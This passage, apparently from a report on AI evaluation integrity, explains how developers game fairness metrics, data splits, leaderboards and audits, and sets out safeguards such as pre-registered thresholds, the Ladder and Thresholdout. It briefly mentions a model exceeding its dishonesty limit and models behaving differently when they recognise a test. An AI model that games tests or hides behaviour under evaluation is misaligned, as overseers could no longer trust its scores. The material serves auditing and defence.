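The fourth doesn't prevent a gradual decline either. Suppose three developers each block 95% of dangerous requests, and one of them releases a new model that blocks only 70%. The other two could then drop to 80% and 75% and still be more protective than the first. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards collectively. A company can't solve this problem through its own policy, because if it alone held to 95%, it might lose customers to the least careful developer without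 making anyone much safer.

### What a threshold that holds would look like

Suppose a developer runs alignment tests a month before a planned release to check whether its model behaves as intended. The model deceives users more often than the developer's standard allows, so the developer shelves it.

That would be good evidence that a company's own standard can stop a release, even when stopping hurts the company. With Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, a bad result on an honesty test led only to an explanation. But a standard that held once might not hold under greater pressure. Outsiders would need the score, the required level and the date the developer set that level to know how firm the standard was.

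If the developer later released a new model that met the standard its predecessor had failed, the threshold would have served its purpose of making the developer improve the system. Outsiders could confirm this only if the developer published results for both models on the same tests.

### Whether a company can bind itself

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the novelty of the field explains only part of the shortfall. Independent oversight was especially weak, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover only what companies have published, so a company can get credit for a limit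 it later ignores and no credit for an unpublished standard that stops a release.

Companies are right that early thresholds need revision. MASK counted role-play as lying, a three-month deadline encouraged hasty tests, and nobody had a reliable way to tell whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Keeping a bad threshold for the sake of consistency could make models less safe, for instance if developers trained them to do well on a poor test.

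But this argument applies equally to tightening a threshold, and most of the disputed revisions demanded less of the developer. Anthropic's record is mixed. In March 2025 it added a capability threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell this from legitimate learning unless the company publishes its changes and the reasons for them.

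A company that learns how to set a better threshold rarely needs to apply it to a model it is about to release. It could apply the new threshold to the next model and report how the current model did under the old one. If a company changes a threshold just before a release and doesn't report the result under the old one, its thresholds do little to constrain it, even if the reasons for the change are good.

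The law may eventually make these promises harder to break. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines encourage companies to follow their frameworks, but also to write them vaguely. An official could have quickly checked a threshold of "less than 1 out of 2", whereas "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" is very hard to violate. Unless the law also requires measurable limits, companies that publish them will take on a legal risk that competitors with vaguer commitments avoid.

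## Making a failing system pass without changing the threshold

Suppose the welfare office publishes its 80% threshold for recall and nobody can change it, but the benefit-claims tool still finds only 75% of frauds. The tool's developers could lower its operating threshold, as the British police chiefs did, or they could leave the tool alone and change how they test it. Most ways of changing the test leave evidence, usually a count that doesn't add up or a score that falls when someone tests the system on fresh cases.

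### Switching the metric or the groups

*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways to make an unfair model look fair. In "inter-metric" hacking, a developer tries many fairness metrics and publishes a favourable one. In "intra-metric" hacking, the developer keeps the metric but changes which characteristics, such as race or age, go into the analysis.

One test of a model that predicts how much medical care people use compared Black and white people on 12 metrics. Eight showed a bias against Black people and four showed a bias against white people. A company accused of discriminating against Black patients could truthfully publish any of those four and omit the other eight. Some disagreement between metrics is unavoidable when base rates differ between groups, so omitting an unfavourable metric doesn't prove that the company was gaming the evaluation. The omission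 is more suspicious if the published metric has little to do with the harm people complain about, or differs from the one in the company's earlier documents.

Testing more characteristics can also hide a gap. The survey data behind the model had 134 yes/no characteristics. One metric, the difference in recall between the races, was 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8, which made it statistically significant. After a Bonferroni correction for 134 comparisons, the interval ran from −9.3 to 33.4 and the difference was no longer significant. Meding and Hagendorff recommend such corrections, but a vendor could abuse them by testing a hundred characteristics nobody had asked about, such as whether people are widowed, and correcting for all of them. An auditor should therefore check how many comparisons the correction covers and who chose them.

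Developers can also redraw the groups. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, in *One Model Many Scores* (2024), trained 61,440 models to predict whether people in US census data had public health insurance. They measured each model's fairness by the larger of two gaps between racial groups, in recall and in the false positive rate, so that 0 means equal treatment and 1 is the worst possible score. Then they varied only the evaluation:

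- whether to compare every racial group separately or merge all minorities into one group;
- whether to leave some racial groups out of the test;
- whether to test on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles or US citizens.

These choices give 28 ways to evaluate the same model. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart. The researchers examined two models closely. When they tested every group separately on the full data, one model scored 1.000 and the other 0.638, but each could get a perfect 0 under some other evaluation.

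Part of this spread probably comes from tiny groups. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and if only two of its members have insurance, its recall can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The largest gap between any two groups can therefore reach 1 by chance. This makes the study better evidence of how easily the score moves than of how unfair the models were.

Merging small groups makes the score more stable, but it can hide harm to one of them. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 3% of the majority, 2% of a minority of 900 people and 12% of another minority of 100. The merged minority rate is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%, the same as the majority's, so the tool looks fair.

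Simson and colleagues suggest a multiverse analysis, which means running every plausible evaluation and looking at the whole range of scores. If a developer's published score is better than nearly all the others, the developer should have to explain why that evaluation was the right one.

### Choosing favourable data

A developer who keeps the metric and the groups can still choose the data. Developers usually divide their data at random into a part for training and a part for testing, and another random split gives a slightly different model and score. Black, Gillis and Hall, in *D-Hacking* (2024), tried ten splits on each of two lending datasets. They trained four types of model to reduce the gap between the shares of men and women who got a favourable prediction. Here are the gaps, in percentage points:

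| | Mortgages: average of ten splits | Mortgages: one chosen split | German credit: average of ten splits | German credit: one chosen split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

The chosen split is the one on which logistic regression did best. On the mortgage data, logistic regression was on average about twice as unfair as the other model types, but anyone who saw only that split would have picked logistic regression as the fairest.

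The German credit result is less striking than it looks. The four averages are so close that "worst" means little, and the test sets seem to have held only about 200 people. With so few people, the gap between men and women has a standard error of around seven points, so one very low figure in ten splits isn't surprising. For the same reason, a developer with a small dataset can easily find a flattering split.

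Black and colleagues coined "d-hacking" by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers rerun an analysis until the result looks significant. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) later repeated their warning that gains in fairness may not carry over to new data. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) presents a statistical test of whether a model has a fairer alternative. It recommends splitting the data several times and reporting the median p-value, since one lucky split has little effect on the median.

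Trying many models can also be proper, as when a company searches for the less discriminatory alternative that US law may expect it to adopt. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a rule for when to stop. The company states in advance what it costs to train another model and what a reduction in the gap is worth. It then keeps training models that meet its business needs until an upper estimate of the expected improvement from one more, allowing for chance in the test data, is no longer worth the cost. In experiments with credit and housing data, the expected gain fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases fewer than ten were enough.

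A company that follows such a rule can show a court why it trained 60 models and kept one. It should still test the chosen model on data it didn't use to make the choice, because the best score out of 60 is usually partly due to luck.

The company can also skew the results by choosing which records an auditor sees. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that gives its auditor a sample of its data, which a regulator can later compare with the full data. The researchers built samples that raised the impact ratio as far as possible without failing any of seven statistical tests for representativeness. On US income data, the true ratio was 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. The highest ratio in an undetected sample was 0.95 when the sample contained a tenth of the records, and 0.84 when it contained a fifth. Both figures come from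 a method that uses only real people's records and changes how likely each one is to be included in the sample.

On three of the seven datasets, a sample could reach 0.80 undetected at either size, but on the other four, none got above 0.54. The researchers assumed that the company knew which tests the regulator would run and could draw samples repeatedly until one passed. Larger samples left less room for manipulation. The simplest defence is for the auditor to draw the sample, and Lafargue and colleagues advise against letting the company choose it freely.

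### Retesting until the system passes

Even a sample drawn fairly can produce a misleading pass if the developer can ask for another one. Suppose a tool must score at least 70% on 200 frauds, and its true recall is 68%. It has about a 30% chance of passing, because a sample of 200 can easily contain a few more easy cases than usual. If the developer repeats the test with 200 new frauds each time, the chance of at least one pass in five tests is

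1 − 0.70⁵ ≈ 83%

The best of the five scores would average about 72%. A report that gave only that score would overstate the tool's performance, even if it described that test accurately.

The developer can avoid this by combining the results of all the tests, or the office can use a stricter rule from the start:

| Tests run | Chance that at least one score reaches 70% | Chance that the combined score reaches 70% | Chance that at least one confidence interval lies wholly at or above 70% |
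|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 51% | 21% | 1% |
| 5 | 83% | 9% | 3% |
| 10 | 97% | 3% | 5% |

When the developer combines the results, each new test makes a wrong pass less likely, because the score is based on more cases. The strict rule also works well, but its error rate still grows with every attempt.

Teams often retest for good reasons, such as checking whether a bug fix worked. If the fix changed the tool, combining old and new results would misrepresent the new version, so the team needs a fresh test of the final version and a note of how many tests came before. If the fix did nothing, the team has only given the tool another chance to pass by luck, perhaps without realising it. Records of test runs, or bills for labelling new cases, will usually show how many attempts there were.

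### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer can submit several versions of a model at once and publish the best score. The best-documented dispute about this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public leaderboard of language models. Its scores come from the votes of visitors, who type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the leaderboard let developers test unreleased models privately and keep the results to themselves. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, or 43 including those on a separate vision leaderboard. To see what a developer could gain, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models from other developers ranked between them. Two different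 versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes the highest of several noisy scores benefits from the noise. Each copy had a margin of error of about 20 points, and the best of 27 identical copies with that margin would, on average, score about 20 points above its true level.

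LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks towards zero as visitors cast fresh votes after the release. More votes reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck, but they don't remove the advantage of choosing the variant that voters really like best. LMArena considers that advantage "a positive thing", The Decoder reported. It is positive for a customer who wants what the voters want, but a hospital that cares about accuracy might be better off with a less popular variant.

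Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. The study's simulation is weak evidence because the paper reports inconsistent gains, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, and because, as LMArena points out, the researchers chose the spread between variants arbitrarily. LMArena says that any developer may test as many variants as it has capacity for, but Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew about the option.

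The rules have since become stricter, though developers can still test several variants in private. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until the model has received enough fresh votes. This removes most of the effect of luck on the score. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit on the number of private variants and permanent publication of every score, so that outsiders could see how many attempts a developer made to get a result. Arena still gives private results only to the developer.

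### Testing one model and releasing another

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported that an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model had scored 1,417 on the LMArena leaderboard, enough for second place. The version that people could download was a different one, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

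The fall in rank exaggerates the difference, because many models on the leaderboard have similar scores. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version often gave long, heavily formatted answers with emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the rankings for style, that version fell only from second to fifth, so style seems to explain only part of its advantage.

LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this model was customised to please voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised entries and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But a reader of the announcement could easily have assumed that the downloadable model would do about as well. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing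 chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His account is stronger evidence of intent than the leaderboard could provide.

When a developer launches a model on Arena's site before the general release, Arena now requires written confirmation that it is identical to the public version. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

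A company could also replace its model after an audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much discrimination this could hide. Suppose a hiring tool invites 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women to interview, and an auditor records its decisions on 200 of them. The employer then installs a model that makes the same 200 decisions but favours men wherever else it can. It would like to change 1,000 decisions, by inviting the 500 rejected men and rejecting the 500 invited women. If N is the number of decisions it would like to change, B the number of people audited and s the size of the larger group, the gap between the groups can grow by at least

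(N − B) / s = (1,000 − 200) / 1,000 = 80 percentage points

For example, the new model could invite 90% of the men and 10% of the women. An audit of 500 people would still allow a gap of 50 points. This is a worst case, since it assumes a model flexible enough to memorise the audited decisions and discriminate against everyone else. In the paper's experiments with ordinary models, the hidden gaps were smaller than the formula allows. The auditor can make such a swap much riskier by returning unannounced and testing the live system on new people.

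Even an unchanged model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so its developer can get a misleading pass without swapping anything.

### Training on test material

Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions themselves. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied, "we would never do that". LeCun's remarks don't contradict this denial, because he described using different models for different benchmarks, which is a separate practice.

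The effect of leaked questions is easy to calculate. Suppose the welfare office's assistant gives good answers to 70% of new questions, and a third of the test questions were in its training data. If it now answers all of those correctly, its score is

1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 70% = 80%

The system passes an 80% threshold but is no more useful to claimants than before. This can happen without anyone intending it, because people post test questions online and developers train language models on huge collections of web pages that may include those questions.

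Training a model on material similar to a test can raise its score even if no test question is copied. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data while keeping the total amount of training the same. As the share of conversations from Chatbot Arena rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate against a standard opponent on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests with an AI judge, so the result doesn't establish anything with certainty about the real leaderboard, which uses human voters. That objection is fair, but a large gain on one test with limited gains elsewhere is still a useful warning sign, because a model that has become generally better should improve on related tests too.

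Training the office's assistant on real questions from claimants isn't cheating in itself. It will probably help the assistant serve them better, and the test should reflect that. A high score is a problem when claimants don't benefit from it. To check for this, testers can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. In the example above, the assistant would score 100% on the leaked questions and 70% on the new ones.

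### Leaving out hard cases and narrowing the use

Excluding a handful of cases can turn a fail into a pass. The benefit-claims tool found 150 of 200 frauds, or 75%. If someone removes 13 of the frauds it missed, the rate rises to 150 of 187, or just over 80%. Those 13 files are about 0.13% of the claims in the test.

The person who removes these claims may have a respectable reason, such as missing pages or an unclear label. But fraudulent claims may well have more missing pages than honest ones, and a tool may struggle with the same files that confuse a human. The removal shows in the totals, because 10,000 claims went into the test and only 9,987 have a result. A careful tester reports the exclusions and recalculates the score counting them all as failures, as the researchers in the retinopathy trial did for patients whose photographs the software couldn't read. Here, this gives 75% again.

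A developer can exclude many more cases at once by narrowing the system's declared use. In the earlier example, the tool was much better at detecting undeclared income than false identities. If the vendor says the tool is only for detecting undeclared income, its recall rises from 75% to 84%. This may be the most responsible thing to do if the office looks for false identities another way, but it is gaming if the office keeps relying on the tool for both. Employers in New York can go further and decide that their hiring software falls outside Local Law 144.

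A test result depends as much on the people in the test as on the task. Black and colleagues trained models on mortgage data from one part of Boston and tried them in another. For logistic regression, the gap between men and women was 8.7 points in the original area and 30.6 in the new one. A vendor that tested only in the first area could truthfully report the lower figure, which would badly mislead a bank buying the system for the second. To detect this, someone has to compare the system's declared use with records of where, and on whom, it is actually used.

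### Deliberate gaming and honest mistakes

A researcher who tries ten data splits out of curiosity and keeps the best one gets the same inflated score as a vendor who does it to win a contract. Black and colleagues include both cases in their definition of d-hacking. Meding and Hagendorff use the dispute over the COMPAS risk scores to illustrate fairness hacking, but say they can't assert that either side did it intentionally.

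For this reason, the same remedy often works in both cases. Testing the chosen system again on fresh data corrects a lucky score without anyone having to prove bad faith. Having an auditor draw the sample prevents both rigged and careless selection. These checks take honest teams some time and data, but they protect those teams from fooling themselves, which is probably more common than deliberate gaming.

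A change to a scoring rule can still be right when it is made after the results are known. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, at first marked some of Llama 4's multiple-choice answers wrong because of their wording. It then accepted answers in the form "The best answer is A". According to The Decoder, the score of Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's rose from 49 to 50, although the models themselves hadn't improved. Both sets of scores were public, so readers could judge the correction.

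Intent matters more when an organisation decides what to do about the people involved. A vendor that concealed nine failed tests may have concealed other things, so a customer should recheck the rest of its evidence and perhaps end the contract. A team that made an honest mistake can usually produce the nine results when asked.

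## Fixing thresholds in advance and controlling changes

If a vendor runs ten tests and reports one, the customer can't ask for the other nine results without knowing those tests were run. When the vendor has agreed in advance how many tests to run and what counts as a pass, anyone can compare that plan with what happened. A written plan won't stop a determined cheat, but it makes most tricks visible as differences between the plan and the report.

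### The threshold record

The record needs enough detail for two strangers to run the same test and reach the same verdict. "Recall of at least 80%" isn't enough, because one of them might drop files the tool can't read and the other might count them as errors. Here is a record for a new version of the benefit-claims tool:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Choosing new benefit claims to investigate. An officer reads every flagged file before suspending payments. |
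| System | Version 2, at an operating threshold of 70. Any other version or setting needs its own test. |
| Metrics | Recall, number of claims flagged, and false positive rate by age |
| Pass thresholds | At least 160 of 200 frauds found (80%), with the lower end of the 95% interval at 70% or higher. No more than 500 claims flagged. |
| Reasons | A neighbouring office's tool found 80% within the same limit. Investigators can read 500 files. |
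| Groups | The false positive rate for under-30s may be at most 1.5 times the rate for older claimants. The office also reports results by sex and country of birth, without a limit. |
| Test set | 10,000 claims that the developers have never seen. The risk team holds the correct answers. |
| Sample size | 200 frauds. A tool with a true recall of 75% has a 6% chance of finding 160 of them, and a tool with a true recall of 85% has a 98% chance. |
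| Analysis | Wilson interval. Files the tool can't process count as errors. No exclusions after scoring. |
| Attempts | Two. After a fail, the developers learn only that the tool failed. |
| Decision after a fail | The office's director chooses between repair and abandonment, on the risk officer's advice. |
| Results already known | 75% recall in development. Nobody has run version 2 on the test claims. |
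| Approval | Head of fraud operations and risk officer, 4 May |

People are most likely to leave out the results they already know, but recording them is the best protection against a circular threshold. The condition on the interval would matter if most of the test set turned out to be unusable. With all 200 frauds, the condition seems redundant, because a tool that finds 160 has an interval starting at 74%. With only 50 frauds left, a tool that found 40 would still score 80%, but its interval would start at 67%.

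The limit for age groups needs a reason too. If the tool flags 340 honest people, a ratio of 1.5 means it flags about 47 in every 1,000 honest younger claimants and 32 in every 1,000 older ones. The office has to decide whether it could defend those 15 extra investigations per 1,000 to the people concerned.

A team could also write the record after the test and backdate it. To prevent this, the office can give a copy to an outsider on the day of signing. If the contents are confidential, the office can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone edited the file.

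### When a change is legitimate

Sometimes the team will find a real mistake in the record after seeing results. Five questions help to separate a correction from threshold gaming:

1. Would the people who approved the record have accepted the reason before they knew the results?
2. Does the reason hold whether or not the change makes the system pass?
3. Does the organisation publish the result under both the old and the new threshold?
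4. Did someone other than the system's owner approve the change?
5. Has the organisation told the people whom the change affects?

Suppose the tool finds 150 of the 200 frauds and fails. The team then rechecks the 50 frauds it missed and discovers that 13 of those claimants were honest. Recall rises to 150 out of 187, or just over 80%. Anyone would have agreed in advance that the office should correct wrong labels, but the team checked only the labels whose correction could raise recall. If it also rechecks the 150 frauds that the tool found, and 20 of those turn out to be honest, recall is 130 out of 167, or 78%, and the tool fails again.

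People who know the result are poor judges of what they would have accepted without it, so the office could describe the proposed change to a reviewer who hasn't seen the scores and doesn't know which way the change would move them. Publishing the results both with and without the change is even easier and probably helps the most, because readers can then judge the change without guessing anyone's motives.

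The British police chiefs who lowered their face-search threshold would have failed at least the last question, because neither the public nor the regulator knew about the change. Anthropic adopted a narrower security standard eight days before a release. It published the new standard, but not an assessment under the old wording.

Changes that protect people shouldn't have to wait for all of this. If the office discovers that the tool is suspending payments to hundreds of honest claimants, it should raise the operating threshold or switch the tool off that day, and complete the paperwork afterwards.

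### Why a test set wears out

Labelling 10,000 claims is expensive, so the office will want to reuse them for the next version. But every result it releases gives the developers some information about the hidden answers, and they can fit the tool to those claims without meaning to.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how reusing held-out data can make a worthless classifier look accurate. The experiment used records with 10,000 random attributes each and a random yes/no label, so no model could be expected to label new records correctly more than half the time. The training set had 10,000 records, and another 10,000 were held out. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training data, and kept only those that also did so in the held-out data. A classifier built from 500 of these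 attributes was right on over 63% of the held-out records, because the analyst had already used those records to choose the attributes.

The simplest protection is to have somebody outside the development team hold the test set and run the tests. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, divides its hidden data in two. Competitors see their scores on one part during the contest, and the other part decides the final ranking. An organisation can also replace some or all of the test cases from time to time. It should then run the last approved version on the new cases too, because a higher score may only mean that the new cases are easier.

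Limiting the number of attempts also helps, particularly if developers learn only whether they passed. If they may submit five versions to the same test set and choose each one based on the earlier verdicts, there is one possible first version, two possible second versions (one after a pass and one after a fail), then four, eight and sixteen, for a total of 31. A Bonferroni correction would therefore divide the 5% error rate by 31 rather than 5, and many good versions would fail such a strict test.

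*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) offers a less wasteful method, aimed at the small test sets common in medicine. When a version passes, its share of the 5% goes to later tests. The method can also account for the similarity between successive versions, which tend to make the same mistakes. In the paper's experiments, it approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods while controlling the risk of approving any bad one.

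The welfare office has an easier problem because its testing stops at the first pass. The only way for the developers to reach a second attempt is to fail the first, so there are two possible versions to count. Allowing two attempts therefore at most doubles the 6% chance that a tool with a true recall of 75% passes, even if both attempts use the same claims.

### The Ladder

Some organisations want to give developers scores and not just verdicts. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a method for competition leaderboards that reveals a new score only when it is clearly better than the last. It works like this:

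1. The organiser chooses a margin, for example two percentage points.
2. A developer submits a version, and the organiser scores it privately on the hidden test set.
3. If the score beats the best released score by more than the margin, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and releases it.
4. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the previous best score.

Here are five versions of the benefit-claims tool, with a margin of two points:

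| Version | Actual score | Score needed for a new release | Released score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.5% | Any | 70% |
| 2 | 71.0% | Above 72% | 70% |
| 3 | 73.5% | Above 72% | 74% |
| 4 | 75.5% | Above 76% | 74% |
| 5 | 76.5% | Above 76% | 76% |

The developers never learn that version 2 found one more fraud than version 1, so they can't keep a change just because it happened to catch that fraud. With two-point steps, new scores can be released only about 50 times, however many versions the developers submit.

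Blum and Hardt tested this with an attack. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the sets that scored better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them. Each of those sets contains a slight hint about the hidden answers, and the vote combines the hints. With 4,000 hidden labels, the attack quickly gave an entry with no real ability a high score on an ordinary leaderboard, but it gained little against the Ladder. They also reran a Kaggle contest of 1,785 submissions using the Ladder, and the top ten hardly changed. Competitors had barely overfitted in that contest, so the rerun mainly shows that the Ladder doesn't disturb honest competition.

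The method comes with a proof that the released score stays close to the true performance of the best version so far. If k is the number of submissions and n the number of test cases, the error is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The error therefore grows very slowly with the number of submissions, but the guarantee is weak for small tests. By the paper's more exact formula, with 100 submissions and 10,000 test cases, the released score could still be off by about 15 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. With ten submissions and 200 frauds, it could be off by more than 50 points, which makes the guarantee useless. The Ladder will usually do much better than its worst case, as the attack suggests, but the proof does not justify relying on it with a small test. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically with a significance test,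 though they call this use of the test "primarily heuristic".

The Ladder gives no score for a version that falls short of the best so far, so a developer can't see how much worse an update is. It can also fail if one competitor uses several accounts and pools the feedback from them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An organiser can avoid this by keeping a single ladder for all competitors.

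### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, answers a wider range of questions. A developer might ask for a model's accuracy, or for how often one attribute occurs together with fraud. The developer has full access to the training data, while a custodian holds the other data and follows these steps:

1. Set a tolerance, such as four percentage points, and a budget for the number of times the held-out data may contradict the training data.
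2. For each question, compute the answer on both sets of data.
3. If the two answers differ by less than the tolerance, give the developer the answer from the training data. A little random noise in the tolerance keeps its exact position hidden.
4. If they differ by more, give the answer from the held-out data with some random noise added, and deduct one from the budget.
5. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

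Suppose a model is right on 90% of the training cases and 88% of the held-out ones. Thresholdout returns 90%, so the developer learns only that the two figures roughly agree. If the figures are 95% and 80%, it returns something like 80.6%, which is enough to show that the model has overfitted but too imprecise to exploit. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the analyst from mistaking overfitting for real accuracy. When 20 of the attributes were informative, the analyst could still build a good classifier.

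Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can be enormous as long as few of them reveal overfitting. But the proof requires far more data than most organisations have. For 100 questions, a budget of ten, and answers within five points of the truth at 95% confidence, the formula gives about 55 million held-out cases. By a standard worst-case calculation, using fresh cases for every question would take about 166,000 in total. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their own experiment and say that the settings in the proof aren't meant to be applied directly.

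Thresholdout is also unsuitable for deciding whether a system has passed. In the example, the developer is told the score is 90% when the held-out score is 88%, so a model could appear to meet an 89% threshold that it actually missed. Both algorithms are more useful during development, at companies with huge test sets and many versions to compare. A welfare office with 200 known frauds would do better to report only whether a system passed, and to set aside some claims for the final test.

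### Clinical trials and switched outcomes

Medicine has the longest experience with pre-specification. Before a clinical trial starts, researchers register it in a public database and list the outcomes they will measure. Several places require this by law. Hundreds of journals also endorse the CONSORT reporting rules, which require a published report to cover every pre-specified outcome and declare any change.

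Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether this happens. For all 67 trials that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015, they compared the published outcomes with those in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial. If a report declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported. When they found an undeclared discrepancy, they sent the journal a letter for publication.

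| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Trials needing a letter | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

The count of 58 trials overstates the problem for primary outcomes, the most important results. The 22 trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported nearly all their primary outcomes correctly, yet 20 needed a letter, mostly because of missing secondary outcomes or undeclared new ones. Across all five journals, researchers left out 45% of the secondary outcomes and added 365 undeclared outcomes. Still, 13 of the 67 trials failed to report at least one primary outcome, which is the closest equivalent to dropping a pass threshold.

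Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge whether the changes altered anyone's conclusions. They cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, in which the typical study found discrepancies in the primary outcomes of 31% of trials. Eight of those studies also checked whether the changes favoured statistically significant results, and found that they did in half the trials.

COMPare showed that researchers often depart from their plans even when the plans are public, and that journals are reluctant to correct the record. It had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so it can't show how much worse reporting would be without a register. Registration made it possible to catch the discrepancies, but checking each trial took between one and seven hours. A register of AI thresholds would also need someone with the time to check it, and a standard format would make the checking faster.

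There seems to be no similar audit for AI, so nobody knows how often developers switch metrics or thresholds between plan and report. Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis, to guard against d-hacking. This is sensible, but they based it on an analogy with other sciences and didn't test whether it works. Among individual cases, the retinopathy trial held its system to levels set beforehand, but xAI released a model that far exceeded its own published limit on dishonesty.

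### Independent testers and who pays them

The organisation that wants a pass often pays the tester. Under New York City's hiring law, for example, employers choose their own auditors, so an auditor known for failing clients' tools may lose business. A vendor can also hire several testers and publish only the best report, which misleads in the same way as repeated testing. If each of three testers draws a separate sample, a tool with a 30% chance of passing one test has a 66% chance of passing at least one.

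Such reports can still be worth reading. Essex Police, for example, paused its use of live face recognition because of a study it had commissioned. The terms of the contract probably matter more than the source of the money. The tester should receive the same fee whatever the result and be free to publish a failing result. It also helps if the buyer or a regulator picks the tester. A regulator could even charge all vendors a levy and assign testers itself, though it would need the staff to run the scheme.

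Testers also need access to the models. METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for frontier developers. A company that adopted it would give external evaluators access to its most capable model versions, including versions with minimal safeguards, and to the models' reasoning traces. Models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one are exempt. If the developer alone decides which models qualify, an outsider should check that decision too. METR says the template isn't its view of an ideal framework.

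### Agreeing changes in advance

A threshold fixed for one version is awkward for software that changes every few months. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an answer for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device and, if the FDA authorises both, make those changes later without a new application.

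The plan has to describe each change, how it will be developed and tested, and its benefits and risks. In the December 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to set acceptance criteria in advance and to compare the changed device with both the original and the latest version. These comparisons would reveal a gradual decline. If a change fails its test, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't make the change. It may retest only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. That might include a corrupted data file but not an unlucky sample.

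To revise the plan, manufacturers generally have to submit a new application, preferably with a marked-up copy that shows every change. Departing from the plan would generally put the device in breach of federal law, and the FDA could have it seized. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers use the labelling to tell users that the device has such a plan and how updates have affected its performance.

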